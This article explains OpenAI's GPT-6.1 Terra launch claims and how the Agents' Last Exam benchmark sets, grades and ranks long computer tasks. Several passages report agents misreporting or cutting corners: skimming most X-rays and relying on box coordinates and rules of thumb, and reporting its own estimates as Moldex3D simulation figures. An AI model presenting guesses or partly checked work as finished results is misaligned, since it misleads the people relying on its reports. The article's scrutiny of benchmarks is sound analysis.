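# GPT-6.1 Terra's results on Agents' Last Exam and other computer-use tests

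## The model and what OpenAI announced

GPT-6.1 Terra is an artificial intelligence model from OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 26 October 2026, placing it between its cheapest model and its most capable ones in both price and capability. The model takes in text and images and writes text, including commands for operating a computer. OpenAI focused the launch on the model's ability to use a computer, and its main evidence for that ability is the model's results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks done on a computer. A group led by the University of California, Berkeley created the test.

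OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*, recommends the model for ordinary office work such as drafting proposals, interpreting technical drawings, filling out forms and editing videos. It suggests that developers use Terra for high-volume, repetitive jobs, such as reading incoming invoices and entering their details into accounting software. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Terra for faster, better-performing AI agents*, describes Terra as a compromise, a faster and cheaper choice for simpler tasks that do not need the more advanced GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI still directs customers with the most complex coding work to GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, according to the Korean news report *오픈AI, API 가격 50% 낮춘 'GPT-6.1 테라' 공개* (최, 2026).

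### Where Terra stands among OpenAI's models

The number in these models' names is the generation, and the word is the tier, which is roughly a price class. The tiers, from highest to lowest, are Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI updates them at different times, so a higher number does not always mean a stronger model. When GPT-6.1 Terra came out, the strongest model on sale was GPT-6 Astra.

| Tier | What OpenAI offers it for | Newest version on 26 October 2026 | Released |
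|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | The best results, at the highest price | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 |
| Sol | Nearly Astra's ability at a fifth of the token price | GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September 2026 |
| Terra | Fast computer use and everyday writing | GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October 2026 |
| Luna | Everyday work at scale, at the lowest price | GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 |

The descriptions of Astra, Sol and Luna follow the product cards in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, from the end of September. The cards don't include Terra, whose newest version at the time was GPT-5.6 Terra, from the summer. OpenAI went straight from that model to GPT-6.1 Terra, so the Terra launch post measures progress against a GPT-5.6 model, while the Astra and Sol models in its other comparisons are only weeks old.

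Terra fills the gap between Sol and Luna, according to Schenck's (2026) article for general readers, *GPT-6.1 Terra makes a strong case for being OpenAI's best bang*. Readers who remember OpenAI's earlier naming can think of it as the "mini" model. Box, a cloud storage company that offers OpenAI's models to its customers, writes in its developer documentation that GPT-5.6 Terra roughly corresponds to the mini tier of earlier GPT-5 families.

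A business can use more than one tier. In a post about the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI advised customers to weigh the stakes, the consequences of an error, the urgency and the scale of the work, and said the right balance can change from one step of a job to the next. A company might pay for Sol while a coding project is still unclear and use a cheaper model for the routine steps. OpenAI said even GPT-5.6 Luna, from the bottom tier, matched the leading models of a year before at roughly 6% of the cost per task.

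OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We're in the 'AGI Era' With Release of GPT-6 Astra* reports that paying users then got access in waves. GPT-6 Sol followed later that month, and GPT-6.1 Sol replaced it a week later, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). OpenAI had also planned a GPT-6.1 Astra but held it back because of how the model behaved, as Schenck (2026) reported at the end of September in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*. That is why the Terra post compares Terra with GPT-6 Astra.

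On 17 November, three weeks after Terra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol, for everyday work, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the model for a customer's hardest projects. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that by OpenAI's figures the new Astra scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. None of the claims made at Terra's launch are about these newer models.

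### Who can use it

Subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans got access on launch day through ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's tool for writing software. Wheatley describes ChatGPT Work as the part of ChatGPT that completes work for a user in other companies' applications and in web browsers. GPT-6.1 Sol had launched in the same two products a month earlier and was not yet available in ordinary Chat, according to AI Watch's *OpenAI、Astra並み性能を5分の1の価格で実現した「GPT-6.1 Sol」をリリース* (2026).

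Developers use GPT-6.1 Terra through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model. They pay by usage, at half the standard rates for GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Subscribers instead get a usage allowance, which OpenAI says covers more tasks with GPT-6.1 Terra than with its predecessor, and substantially more than with GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Astra.

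On the same day, OpenAI published its safety tests of the model in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the document in which OpenAI reports such tests.

### The terms behind the claims

Models read and write in tokens, which are small pieces of text or image data. In English, a short, common word is usually one token, and a long, rare word may be several. OpenAI quotes its prices per million tokens and charges more for tokens the model writes than for those it reads. Images use tokens too, so when a model works from screenshots, each one it reads adds to the cost.

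A model writes some of its tokens as working notes before its answer or next action. Users can control how much of this work it does through a setting called reasoning effort, which runs from low to max. More effort often improves the result, but it usually takes more tokens and time. When OpenAI introduced the GPT-5.6 family, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam by 13.1 points with its record score and by 11.4 points at medium effort. Because one model can have several scores on the same test, a comparison is hard to interpret without the effort settings.

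A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed way of scoring them, for comparing models. One benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, covers long professional tasks in 55 fields. GPT-5.6 Sol set a new high of 53.6 on it in the summer of 2026.

A model needs a harness to press a button or open a file. The harness is the program around the model that supplies its context, runs its actions and returns the results. It can affect a score, because a good harness may give the model better tools or a more useful record of its earlier steps. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, therefore names the harness in some of its coding results, such as Claude Fable 5.1 "in Claude Code" at 62 points and Muse Spark 1.3 "in Muse Code" at 54.

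Computer use means that a model operates software by reading screenshots and sending mouse, keyboard or shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). For example, in the invoice job from OpenAI's launch post, the model reads the invoice on the screen and fills in the matching fields of an accounting program. An agent is a model and harness that work through a task like this step by step.

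### How a computer-using agent works

Suppose a user asks the model to enter a supplier's invoice into the accounts. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, along with the user's instruction and a list of available actions. The model has to identify from the screenshot which program is open, what state it is in and where the relevant controls are. It then writes some reasoning, the length of which depends on the effort setting, and ends with an action, such as a click at given pixel coordinates or a line of text to type.

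The harness carries out the action, waits for the software to respond and takes a new screenshot, which completes one loop. It then sends the screenshot to the model with a record of the steps so far, and the next loop starts. If the click opened a blank form, the model can now type the supplier's name. If the click missed the button, the screen will look much the same as before, and the model can try again. The loops continue until the model reports that the task is finished or the harness reaches a limit on time or steps.

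An agent can often work faster through a shell than by clicking. It can rename two hundred files with one command, while doing the same in a file window might take hundreds of loops. For other work, such as checking whether a 3D model matches an architect's drawing, the agent has to look at the image. Clicking also requires precision, since an agent may recognise the right button and still give coordinates that miss it.

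The loop also affects how much a task costs and how long it takes. Every pass adds a screenshot, some reasoning and an action to the record, and the model needs much of that record again on the next pass. OpenAI charges a lower rate for cached input, which is input it has recently processed and stored, but a long task can still use many tokens. The cost falls if the price per token drops, each pass uses fewer tokens or the task takes fewer passes. The time depends on the number of passes and on how long the model and the software take for each one.

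### The performance claims

OpenAI makes four main claims about Terra's performance at computer use. The first three in the table concern Agents' Last Exam. The fourth concerns speed, which Schenck gives as a round factor of three on computer-use tasks.

| GPT-6.1 Terra against | OpenAI's claim | Conditions stated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15 percentage points higher, at about one-third of the cost | Medium reasoning effort |
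| GPT-6 Astra | Performance on par, at one-tenth of the price per token | No separate effort setting; the claim directly follows the medium-effort result |
| Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic | About nine times lower cost per task | Max effort; over three times the token efficiency and one-fourth of the price per token |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Over three times faster | Computer-use tasks |

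A gain of 15 percentage points is a difference between two scores, such as 30% and 45%, whereas a 15% improvement on 30% would reach only 34.5%. Token efficiency is how few tokens a model needs for the work.

The cost comparison with GPT-6 Astra uses price per token, and the one with Claude Opus 5.5 uses cost per task. Price per token is the rate on OpenAI's price list, which stays the same however the model performs. Cost per task is the bill for all the tokens the model reads and writes during a task, averaged over the tasks in the test.

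## How Agents' Last Exam sets and grades a task

Agents' Last Exam (ALE) came out in June 2026. A Berkeley-led group (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) built it with more than 250 industry experts. Snorkel AI, which makes training data and tests for AI models, helped fund the work and publishes a ranking of the results.

The group began by asking why AI models kept beating records in mathematics and programming while the wider economy had changed little. They argue that developers improve what popular tests measure, and few tests measured long jobs in fields such as finance, law and manufacturing. In a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam* (2026), Yiyou Sun, the paper's first author, said that most tests of agents concentrate on computing and mathematics, which make up about 7% of the American job market. By the group's count, 16 major benchmarks together left out 13 of the 55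 fields that ALE covers. Poor tests may be only part of the explanation, since businesses can also be slow to adopt tools that work.

The name is a play on Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert-level questions. Sun regretted the name by the time of the talk and would have preferred "Agent's First Exam".

### Turning finished projects into tasks

The group chose the fields by starting with O\*NET, a US government database that describes what people in each occupation do and which software they use. A language model screened its 1,016 entries for work done mainly at a computer, which left 117 occupation codes. The group arranged these into 51 subfields and added four for newer work that the government's 2018 list of occupations does not cover. The 55 subfields fall into 13 industry groups.

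The tasks come from professionals, who upload past projects that took days or weeks. Each upload includes a description, the input files, the software, the expected result and a way to check it. The project has to match how people in the field really work and be long enough. Sun and colleagues would reject "apply a color filter" to a video as too small, but they would accept moving a running cheetah into footage of another race, because the agent has to track the animal, cut it out, place it in the new scene and match the colours.

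A program also has to be able to check the result. Designing a new role-playing game doesn't qualify because there is no single right answer, but rebuilding an existing game with a particular tool does, because a program can compare the maps and characters with the originals. This requirement makes the grading more reliable but excludes much of what professionals are paid for, such as original design or persuading a client.

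Each proposal then goes through a review like an academic conference's, with verdicts from "major revision" to "strong accept". An engineer builds and tries out the task, and sends it back to the expert if anything is missing. Finally, other experts check that the reference answer is correct, the grading is neither too strict nor too lenient, and the instructions give enough information to finish the task.

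By June the collection held 1,490 task instances, 960 from outside submissions and 530 that the group had commissioned. An instance is one runnable case with its own files and answer. Several instances can share a workflow, and one machining workflow has 18, each for a different part. Of the 1,490 instances, 1,167 were finished and 323 were still waiting for their final check.

### One task from start to finish

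In the machining workflow, the agent plans the path of a cutting tool that will carve a part out of a block of material. It works in PowerMill, a commercial program for planning such cuts. A short script defines the task and has three functions, which run in order:

1. `load()` supplies the description that the agent will read and states what kind of computer the task needs.
2. `start()` prepares that computer. It copies in the project files and opens the software, so every agent begins from the same state.
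3. `evaluate()` runs after the agent has stopped. It checks the agent's files and returns a score from 0 to 1.

The computer is a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software, hosted on Google's cloud service. Most tasks run on a machine with four virtual processors and 16 gigabytes of memory, while 3D rendering and simulation tasks also get a graphics processor. Each machine has four folders. The agent reads the project from `input`, uses the programs in `software` and saves its work in `output`, the only folder it may write to. The fourth folder, `reference`, holds the expert's answer, which the agent cannot access. For the machining workflow, the answer is a 3D model of the correctly cut part.

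The agent then works in the loop of screenshots and actions that the previous section described. Every harness keeps its own tools for typing shell commands and editing files, and the group adds the same 14 desktop tools to each:

| Group | Tools |
|---|---|
| Keyboard (5) | Press a key or shortcut; hold a key down; release it; hold it for a set time; type text |
| Mouse (6) | Move; click; drag; hold a button down; release it; scroll |
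| Other (3) | Take a screenshot; read the cursor's position; wait |

Most tasks don't require an agent to use these tools. The grader checks the finished work, so the agent can either click through a program or write a script. Sun mentioned biology tasks in which agents skip the 3D brain viewer, read the underlying files from the command line and still pass. Graphical software is the main tool for 34% of the public tasks, yet in the June tests most agents made little use of the desktop tools and relied on shell commands. A few tasks require proof that the agent used the intended program, such as a screenshot of a music project with its tracks in place. A high ALE score shows that an agent can finish work on a computer, but it is weaker evidence that the agent can operate graphical software well.

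The harness stops any run that reaches five hours, and the grader scores whatever is in the output folder. The 3.8% of June runs that reached the limit averaged 20.7 out of 100, so unfinished work can still earn credit. The other runs averaged 33.2.

### How the grader scores the work

Professional work comes in many forms, so ALE has several ways to compare an agent's result with the reference.

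| What the agent delivers | How the grader checks it |
|---|---|
| A short answer, such as a code | It must match the right answer exactly |
| A table or a set of figures | Each figure must fall within a set tolerance |
| A 3D shape | A program measures the distance between its surface and the reference surface |
| An image or a rendered scene | An AI model that can read images answers set questions about it |
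| An edited game or simulation | A program runs it with fixed inputs and compares the outcome |
| A written report | A language model marks it against a list of criteria |
| A program or a data pipeline | The grader runs it on tests that the agent has not seen |

Many tasks use more than one of these checks. When several answers would be acceptable, the expert sets a range, and any answer within it earns full credit. Many cutting paths can be correct, so the machining grader checks that the tool avoids collisions and that the finished part has the right shape, rather than looking for one particular path.

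Sun and colleagues call their most common scoring rule gate-and-score. The gate is a condition that the work either meets or fails, such as a file opening without an error. If the work fails the gate, the whole task scores zero. If it passes, the grader goes on to measure quality. As a formula:

score = G × Q

Here G is 1 if the work passes the gate and 0 if it fails, and Q is the quality, from 0 to 1. In the machining workflow, the gate is that the cutting tool must not collide with anything or gouge the part in a simulation. The grader then compares 10,000 points on the surface of the simulated part with the reference:

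Q = 0.70 × (share of points within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share of points within 2 mm)

Suppose that three agents try the same part, with these invented results:

| Agent | Within 0.3 mm | Within 2 mm | Quality (Q) | Collision? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100% | 0.93 | No | 0.93 |
| B | 90% | 100% | 0.93 | Yes | 0 |
| C | 40% | 70% | 0.49 | No | 0.49 |

Agents A and B cut equally accurate parts, but B's tool hits a clamp on the way, so B scores zero. Agent C cuts a much worse part but still scores higher than B. B's zero is reasonable because in a workshop its path could break the tool and ruin the part. The group says it uses gates to stop agents from earning credit for work that only looks close to the right answer.

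Other tasks have less strict rules. Some graders average the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions, and others compare the files in a folder one by one and average the results. A task can also give credit for steps along the way. For example, an agent can earn some credit for downloading a file in the first step even if everything afterwards goes wrong.

The group avoids using an AI model as a judge where ordinary code can do the job. Companies keep updating their models, so a new judge could change the ranking even if the agents stayed the same. A judge that only decides whether a result looks right also has trouble telling correct work from nearly correct work. Code grades 93.2% of the group's published workflows, and an AI model grades the other 6.8%, mostly images, video and other creative work. Snorkel AI's page for the current version, *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, describes the graders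 as "not LLM-as-a-judge", which is slightly too strong.

Where ALE does use a model, the model answers narrow questions, and code turns the answers into a score. In the game-rebuilding task, one question is whether the orange, sun-like circle that identifies the required software appears in the top-left corner of the window. Other questions, such as whether a restored 3D object is complete "enough to pass", leave more to the model's judgement.

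### Mean score and full-pass rate

ALE has two main figures. The mean score averages the task scores, including partial credit, and the full-pass rate is the share of tasks with full credit. These can differ widely. If the three invented results above came from one agent on three tasks, its mean score would be 47% and its full-pass rate would be zero.

The mean score is the full-pass rate plus the partial credit earned on other tasks, so it can never be lower than the full-pass rate. In June, the highest overall mean score was 45.8%, from GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, running in ALE-Claw, the group's own simple harness. It fully passed 23.0% of the tasks and earned an average of about 30% of the credit on the rest.

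The top agent by full-pass rate can also differ from the top agent by mean score. In June, GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's harness, had the best full-pass rate, at 24.0%, but a lower mean score than GPT-5.5 in ALE-Claw.

Companies can therefore quote very different numbers for the same run. OpenAI's record of 53.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol was a mean score, and the model fully passed 30.6% of the tasks, according to *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from Berkeley RDI, the university centre that co-leads the benchmark. The full-pass rate is the better guide for a business that wants to use a model's work without checking it. The mean score is more useful if a person will finish the job, although work that earns 90% of the credit can still contain a mistake that takes a long time to find.

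### The three tiers and the first results

Running every public task is expensive because each attempt by a leading agent cost $3 to $10 on average in June. The group therefore divided the tasks into three tiers so that testers could choose a set that fit their budget.

- **Near-Term** has 67 tasks that the leading agents of the time could at least partly complete.
- **Full-Spectrum** has 55 tasks and covers every subfield. The group designed it for breadth, so it isn't simply a middle level of difficulty.
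- **Last-Exam** has the 38 hardest tasks, on which most agents had a full-pass rate of zero.

Some tasks belong to more than one tier, so the three lists add up to 160, although there are only 152 different tasks. These were the June results for Codex with GPT-5.5:

| Tier | Full-pass rate | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 0.0% | 11.2% |

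The same agent scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, so ALE was much harder. The zero in the last row should be interpreted with care, because the group describes that tier partly as one that most agents fail. When the group repeated the tests three times, this agent's mean scores had standard deviations of 2 to 3 points within each tier, so a gap of a point or two between agents may be due to chance.

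The group also studied why agents fail, using the unsuccessful runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code harness. AI models read the records and attributed 47% of the failures to a poor approach, such as a wrong strategy or giving up early, 31% to missing knowledge or made-up information, and 22% to errors in carrying out the plan. Trouble operating graphical software accounted for only 4% of all failures, perhaps partly because agents so often avoided using it.

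The archived ranking for version 1, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, lists higher scores than these. The best agent there fully passes 38.2% of all tasks and 15.8% of the hardest tier. Codex with GPT-5.5 also scores slightly higher there than in the paper, fully passing 26.6% of all tasks, including one of the 38 hardest. Snorkel AI does not explain this difference.

### Public and private tasks

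If a model has seen a test's answers during training, its score may reflect memory more than ability. To reduce this risk, the group made only 150 of the 1,490 instances public in June and kept 1,017 finished ones private. Anyone can download the instructions and input files for the public tasks. Only people the centre approves can get the answers, and the terms in Berkeley RDI's *Agents Last Exam* forbid using them to train a model or showing them to an agent during a test.

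Companies can still practise on the public tasks. Sun said the group gives AI companies full records of their agents' runs so they can see where their models go wrong. As its main defence, the group plans to replace some public tasks with others from the private pool about every six months, so an agent that had merely learned the old tasks should do worse on the new ones.

The public tasks seem to be a fair sample of the whole. The researchers ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 on the full collection and compared its full-pass rates in each industry group with those on the public tasks. The correlation was 0.89 out of a maximum of 1. The agent did better on the full collection because the public set includes the entire hardest tier. But the check used only one agent, and it can't show whether a later model has been trained specifically on the public tasks.

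### From version 1 to version 1.1

Version 1.1 has 122 public tasks, down from about 150 in version 1. Sun and colleagues give version 1's total as both 150 and 152, while Snorkel AI gives 147. The results in the archived ranking fit 152. For example, a full-pass rate of 34.2% is 52 tasks out of 152, and no whole number out of 147 gives that rate.

The smaller set still covers all 55 subfields, but unevenly. Business and finance, computing and mathematics, and health and medicine have 19 tasks each, while law has two and the social sciences have one. An overall score is therefore weak evidence about an agent's legal work. Snorkel AI now shows a single ranking instead of one for each tier, and has dropped the column of estimated costs. It says private tasks decide the official ranking, but every published full-pass rate matches a whole number of the 122 public tasks.

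Snorkel AI gives no reason for the cut. It could be part of the planned replacement of old tasks, but that should bring in new ones, and at least five of the sample tasks on the version 1 page appear again for version 1.1. The results suggest that the organisers may instead have removed about 30 tasks on which GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, earned almost nothing, perhaps because the tasks were faulty or the testers lacked a software licence. Astra fully passed 52 tasks in each version, and Kimi K3 passed 43 in each. With partial credit, Astra earned the equivalent of about 90 full tasks in version 1 and 89 in version 1.1.

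This is only a guess, and it doesn't fit every model. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 58 full passes to 53, so it either lost some tasks it could do or did worse in a new run.

The change makes a large difference to the scores. Astra's mean score rose from 59.3% to 73.1%, Kimi K3's from 51.6% to 63.0% and Opus 5.5's from 63.2% to 71.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 53.6% to 48.4%, although its effort setting also changed. Astra's rise of 13.8 points is almost as large as the 15-point gain that OpenAI claims for GPT-6.1 Terra, so two models can only be compared fairly on the same version.

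## The tasks: technical drawings, film and video, forms and invoices

An ALE score is an average over more than a hundred jobs, so it doesn't show which ones an agent did well. OpenAI names two of the jobs in its launch post: turning architectural drawings into a 3D model, and making a time-coded, shot-by-shot log of an animated film for a restoration team. The post also mentions forms, invoices and other office work, but as recommended uses of the model, not as test tasks.

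The 15-point gain compares overall ALE scores, so it doesn't measure Terra's performance on either of the named tasks or on any of the recommended uses. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.1 Terra* reports that the model "can interpret technical drawings, complete forms, edit video and build 3D models", which could give the impression that OpenAI had tested all four.

ALE does contain work that resembles those uses. The public task cards, which Agents Last Exam's *Request access to ALE reference (ground-truth) data* lists among the benchmark's datasets, and the examples in the ALE paper suggest these matches:

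| Use that OpenAI recommends | Closest ALE task | What the task leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting technical drawings | Build a 3D model from architectural drawings | Mechanical and electrical drawings |
| Editing videos | Cut a bird out of green-screen footage and place it over a sky | Trimming, sound and titles |
| Filling out forms | Prepare a US tax return from wage documents | Submitting a form on a live website |
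| Entering invoices | Run a company's purchasing, production and billing in Odoo, a business program | Reading the invoices that suppliers send |
| Drafting proposals | Write a memo on whether a private equity firm should invest in a company | Winning over a client |

### Turning architectural drawings into a 3D model

The drawing task OpenAI mentions is probably the one with the file name `2d_drawings_to_3d_building_model`, which Sun and colleagues put in the hardest tier of version 1. Their chart of that tier is sorted by average score, and this task comes last, so the agents of June 2026 did about as badly on it as on anything in the benchmark. OpenAI mentions the task to explain what ALE contains and doesn't say that Terra can complete it.

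The paper names the task but doesn't include its files or grader. According to the paper, experts would use SolidWorks or Rhino, rather than AutoCAD, to turn a 2D blueprint into a 3D model.

Such a job is difficult because the agent has to combine several drawings. A floor plan shows the walls from above, and an elevation shows one side of the building. To place a window, the agent takes the window's position along the wall from the plan and its height from the elevation. If it misreads one of a wall's dimensions, everything it attaches to that wall may be in the wrong place. Rhino can run scripts, so an agent could build the whole model without clicking, but it would still have to understand the drawings.

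A grader could check a building by measuring its surfaces, as in the machining task, or by having an AI model answer questions about pictures of it. Measuring is stricter, because a building can look right in a picture and still have walls of the wrong thickness.

Sun and colleagues describe one 3D animation task in full. The agent receives a motionless 3D figure of a singer, a video of the movements to copy and a list of 19 bone names. It has to use Blender, a 3D graphics program, to give the figure a skeleton and make it move like the person in the video. It hands in the editable Blender file and a preview video.

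The grader first checks that both files exist and that the skeleton moves. It then compares the preview with the reference video, renders the Blender file again to see if it matches the preview, checks the skeleton and puts a few yes-or-no questions to an AI model. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.43 out of 1. Its preview lasted about 4 seconds, while the reference lasted 13.6, and the agent had reduced the movements to avoid distorting the figure. No studio could use that animation, but partial credit for such work, or for an unfinished building, could still raise a model's mean score.

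### Logging an animated film

A shot is a stretch of film between two cuts. A time-coded log lists when each shot starts and ends, usually in hours, minutes, seconds and frames, and describes what it contains. Restorers can use the log to go straight to the shot they need to repair.

Sun and colleagues don't describe this task, so its demands on an agent have to be inferred. A script can find most of the cuts by comparing neighbouring frames and marking large changes. It will have more trouble with a slow dissolve between scenes, or with a flash of lightning that looks like a cut. To write the notes, the agent has to look at the pictures. A ten-minute film at 24 frames per second has 14,400 frames, so the agent has to choose a few from each shot. If the restorers also want a list of damage, the agent could easily miss a scratch that lasts for one frame.

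A medical task in the ALE paper has a similar structure. The agent receives nine chest X-rays. On each one, two readers have each drawn a box around an area of collapsed lung, and the agent has to decide which box is better. It views the images in MicroDicom, a program for medical scans, and records its decisions in three tables with a fixed format.

Two of the tables must match the hidden answers exactly. For the third, the agent must choose the right reader, and the box must overlap sufficiently with the correct one:

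overlap = area that both boxes share ÷ total area that the two boxes cover

The overlap must be at least 0.5, meaning that the shared area is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Two boxes of equal size that share half of their area would fail, because the shared part is only a third of the total.

Claude Code with Opus 4.7 filled in all three tables for all nine patients and scored 0.33. According to its records, it looked at only a few of the images in detail and relied on box coordinates and rules of thumb for the rest. The risk of such shortcuts would be greater in a film with hundreds of shots, where an agent could look closely at the first twenty and still produce a complete, tidy log. A person who only glanced at the log might accept it, so a business using Terra for this kind of work would benefit from checking some entries from the middle and the end.

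### Editing video

ALE accepts only larger video-editing jobs, such as moving the running cheetah into another race. If the agent traces the animal badly, the shot will look wrong even if the colours match well. Trimming a clip or adding a caption would be too small for ALE, although many office workers may want Terra to make just those edits.

In one ALE task, similar to the cheetah example, the agent receives footage of a bird in front of a green screen and a still image of how the finished shot should look. It has to use DaVinci Resolve, a professional editing program, to remove the green, keep the bird's edges intact, place the bird over the sky and export the video.

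The grader samples frames from the result. It first checks that the bird is still there, then compares the outlines in each frame with those in the reference. An AI model also confirms that the agent actually edited the footage and didn't just hand in the original.

Claude Code with Opus 4.7 opened the program and exported a video, but scored zero because it misunderstood what the picture should look like. It produced a plausible clip of a bird against a sky instead of the composition in the still image. This agent lacked the detailed visual reasoning that OpenAI says Terra has, but one failed run by an older model from another company isn't enough to tell whether Terra would do better.

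### Filling out forms and entering invoices

ALE's easiest tier includes a public form-filling task. The agent prepares Form 1040, the main US income tax return, for a wage earner. It starts a small local website, opens it in a browser and reads the taxpayer's instructions and the employer's wage statement. It then works out the form's entries and saves them in a structured file. This is harder than copying a name and address into boxes because the agent has to apply the tax rules. But the agent doesn't have to deal with a login page, an expiring session or a website that rejects the date format.

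Invoice entry has no such close match. None of the 21 public tasks in ALE's business and finance folder consists of reading incoming invoices and entering them into accounting software, the job OpenAI suggests for developers. OpenAI announced no ALE score for Terra that covers this job, but several tasks cover parts of it.

The Odoo task comes closest to the entry part. The agent runs a small company's supply chain: it buys materials, adds freight and similar costs, sends some work to a subcontractor, makes the product in two stages, delivers it, issues the invoice and handles a return. Its result is the final state of the company's database, and it also has to save screenshots as evidence. Invoicing is only one step, so an agent could handle the invoices perfectly and still lose credit for a manufacturing mistake.

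Other tasks cover the reading part:

- **Apple's balance sheet.** The agent finds every required figure in the company's annual report for 2024 and records it in millions of dollars. The values have to be exact. The report comes as a PDF and a web page with readable text, so the agent can search it without looking at an image.
- **A cloud computing bill.** The agent looks for waste in a company's spending on Amazon's cloud service. It gets tables of usage and prices and a picture of the billing dashboard. Three of the problems appear only in the picture, so an agent that skips the image can't find them.
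- **Chinese annual reports.** The agent downloads company reports from a financial website, extracts details of key technical staff and puts them all in one spreadsheet. One version has 300 reports and another has 1,500.

The Chinese reports are the most relevant to OpenAI's advice to use Terra for high-volume work. Both versions of the task require the same kind of work, but the group put the one with 1,500 reports in the hardest tier and the one with 300 in the broad middle set. An agent that can process one document may still fail on a thousand, because it can lose track of its progress, run out of time or meet a layout that its script wasn't written for. A company therefore won't learn much about how Terra would handle ten thousand invoices by testing it on ten.

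### Why agents avoid graphical software

Graphical software is the main tool for 34% of the public tasks, or about 50 of them, but most agents made little use of it in the June runs. Sun and colleagues measured this by sorting the tool calls from those runs into six groups: shell commands, file operations, desktop actions, web browsing, planning and everything else. A tool call is a request from the model to the harness, such as a click or a command.

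Counting calls probably overstates how much of the work agents did on the desktop, because one script can replace a hundred clicks. An agent that did half of a job on the desktop and half in the shell would make far more desktop calls than shell calls.

In one public task, about the board game Go, an agent can easily avoid the intended program. The agent gets a picture of the final position in a professional game, along with the first five moves, and has to reconstruct the rest. The instructions tell it to use Sabaki, a program that displays a Go board. But the result is a short text file listing the moves, which an agent can write without opening Sabaki.

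Sun and colleagues think agents turn to scripts because they lack the specialist knowledge to use professional software, but their own analysis of failures only partly supports this. They attribute 25% of the failures to gaps in specialist knowledge, 30% to a wrong strategy, and 17% to giving up early or leaving out part of the work. There are also simpler explanations. Harnesses such as Codex and Claude Code began as tools for programmers, and a human expert who could write a script might prefer one too.

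Scripts are not enough when only the professional program can produce the answer. In one manufacturing task, the agent has to set up and run a Moldex3D simulation of molten plastic filling a mould, then report the resulting pressures, forces and times, each to within 1% of the reference. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 navigated the program and entered the settings, but some of the figures it reported were its own estimates, and it scored 0.48.

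A music task also requires proof that the agent used a notation program. The agent must turn a recording into a printed score for 27 instruments and include a screenshot of the score open in the program. The same agent exported a music file, but the grader found neither the printed score nor the screenshot, so it gave a zero without checking the notes. Even a valid screenshot would show only that the score was open in the program, not that the agent had written it there.

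Many tasks don't need the desktop. Agents that work only from the command line could attempt 105 of the 152 public tasks in version 1. Codex with GPT-5.5 fully passed 23.3% of those 105 tasks and 24.0% of the whole set, so the other 47 tasks were no harder for it on average. A new model could therefore gain many points on ALE just by writing better scripts.

The launch post advertises "precise computer use", but ALE scores don't distinguish precise clicking from good scripting. Terra's gain could come from either, or from better planning or image understanding. A count of Terra's tool calls would help settle this, since the June figures are for older models and Terra may use the desktop more than they did. OSWorld, which tests shorter tasks in desktop programs and browsers, gives more direct evidence of precise clicking.

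How much this matters to a business depends on its software. Many companies do their accounts on a supplier's website. If the website is the only way to use the software, an agent has to fill in forms one field at a time and can't use the shortcuts that ALE allows.

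## The 15-point gain: what was compared with what

OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.1 Terra scores 15 percentage points above GPT-5.6 Terra on ALE applies to one reasoning-effort setting, medium. The launch post includes a chart of the new model's scores at all five settings. LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results, recorded these values from it on launch day:

| Reasoning effort | GPT-6.1 Terra's score | Change from the setting below |
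|---|---|---|
| Low | 55.9% | |
| Medium | 57.6% | +1.7 |
| High | 57.2% | −0.4 |
| Xhigh | 58.5% | +1.3 |
| Max | 60.0% | +1.5 |

Extra reasoning effort adds little: the model gains 4.1 points between the lowest setting and the highest, and at medium it already earns 96% of its best score. The small dip at high effort is probably due to chance. The overall gain may be small because an agent gets feedback from the software at every step, so it can notice many mistakes without reasoning about them beforehand. More reasoning also can't supply a fact about a specialist program that the model never learned.

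OpenAI labels the chart "Agents' Last Exam v1", although the official ranking had already moved to version 1.1. Using the older version makes sense because OpenAI had published version 1 scores for GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6 Astra, but it also makes it easy to compare scores that were measured differently. For example, LLM Reference ranks Terra's 60.0 in the same list as a 75.8 that Google measured on version 1.1 and a 39.5 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon that counts only fully completed tasks.

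### Which of ALE's two figures OpenAI uses

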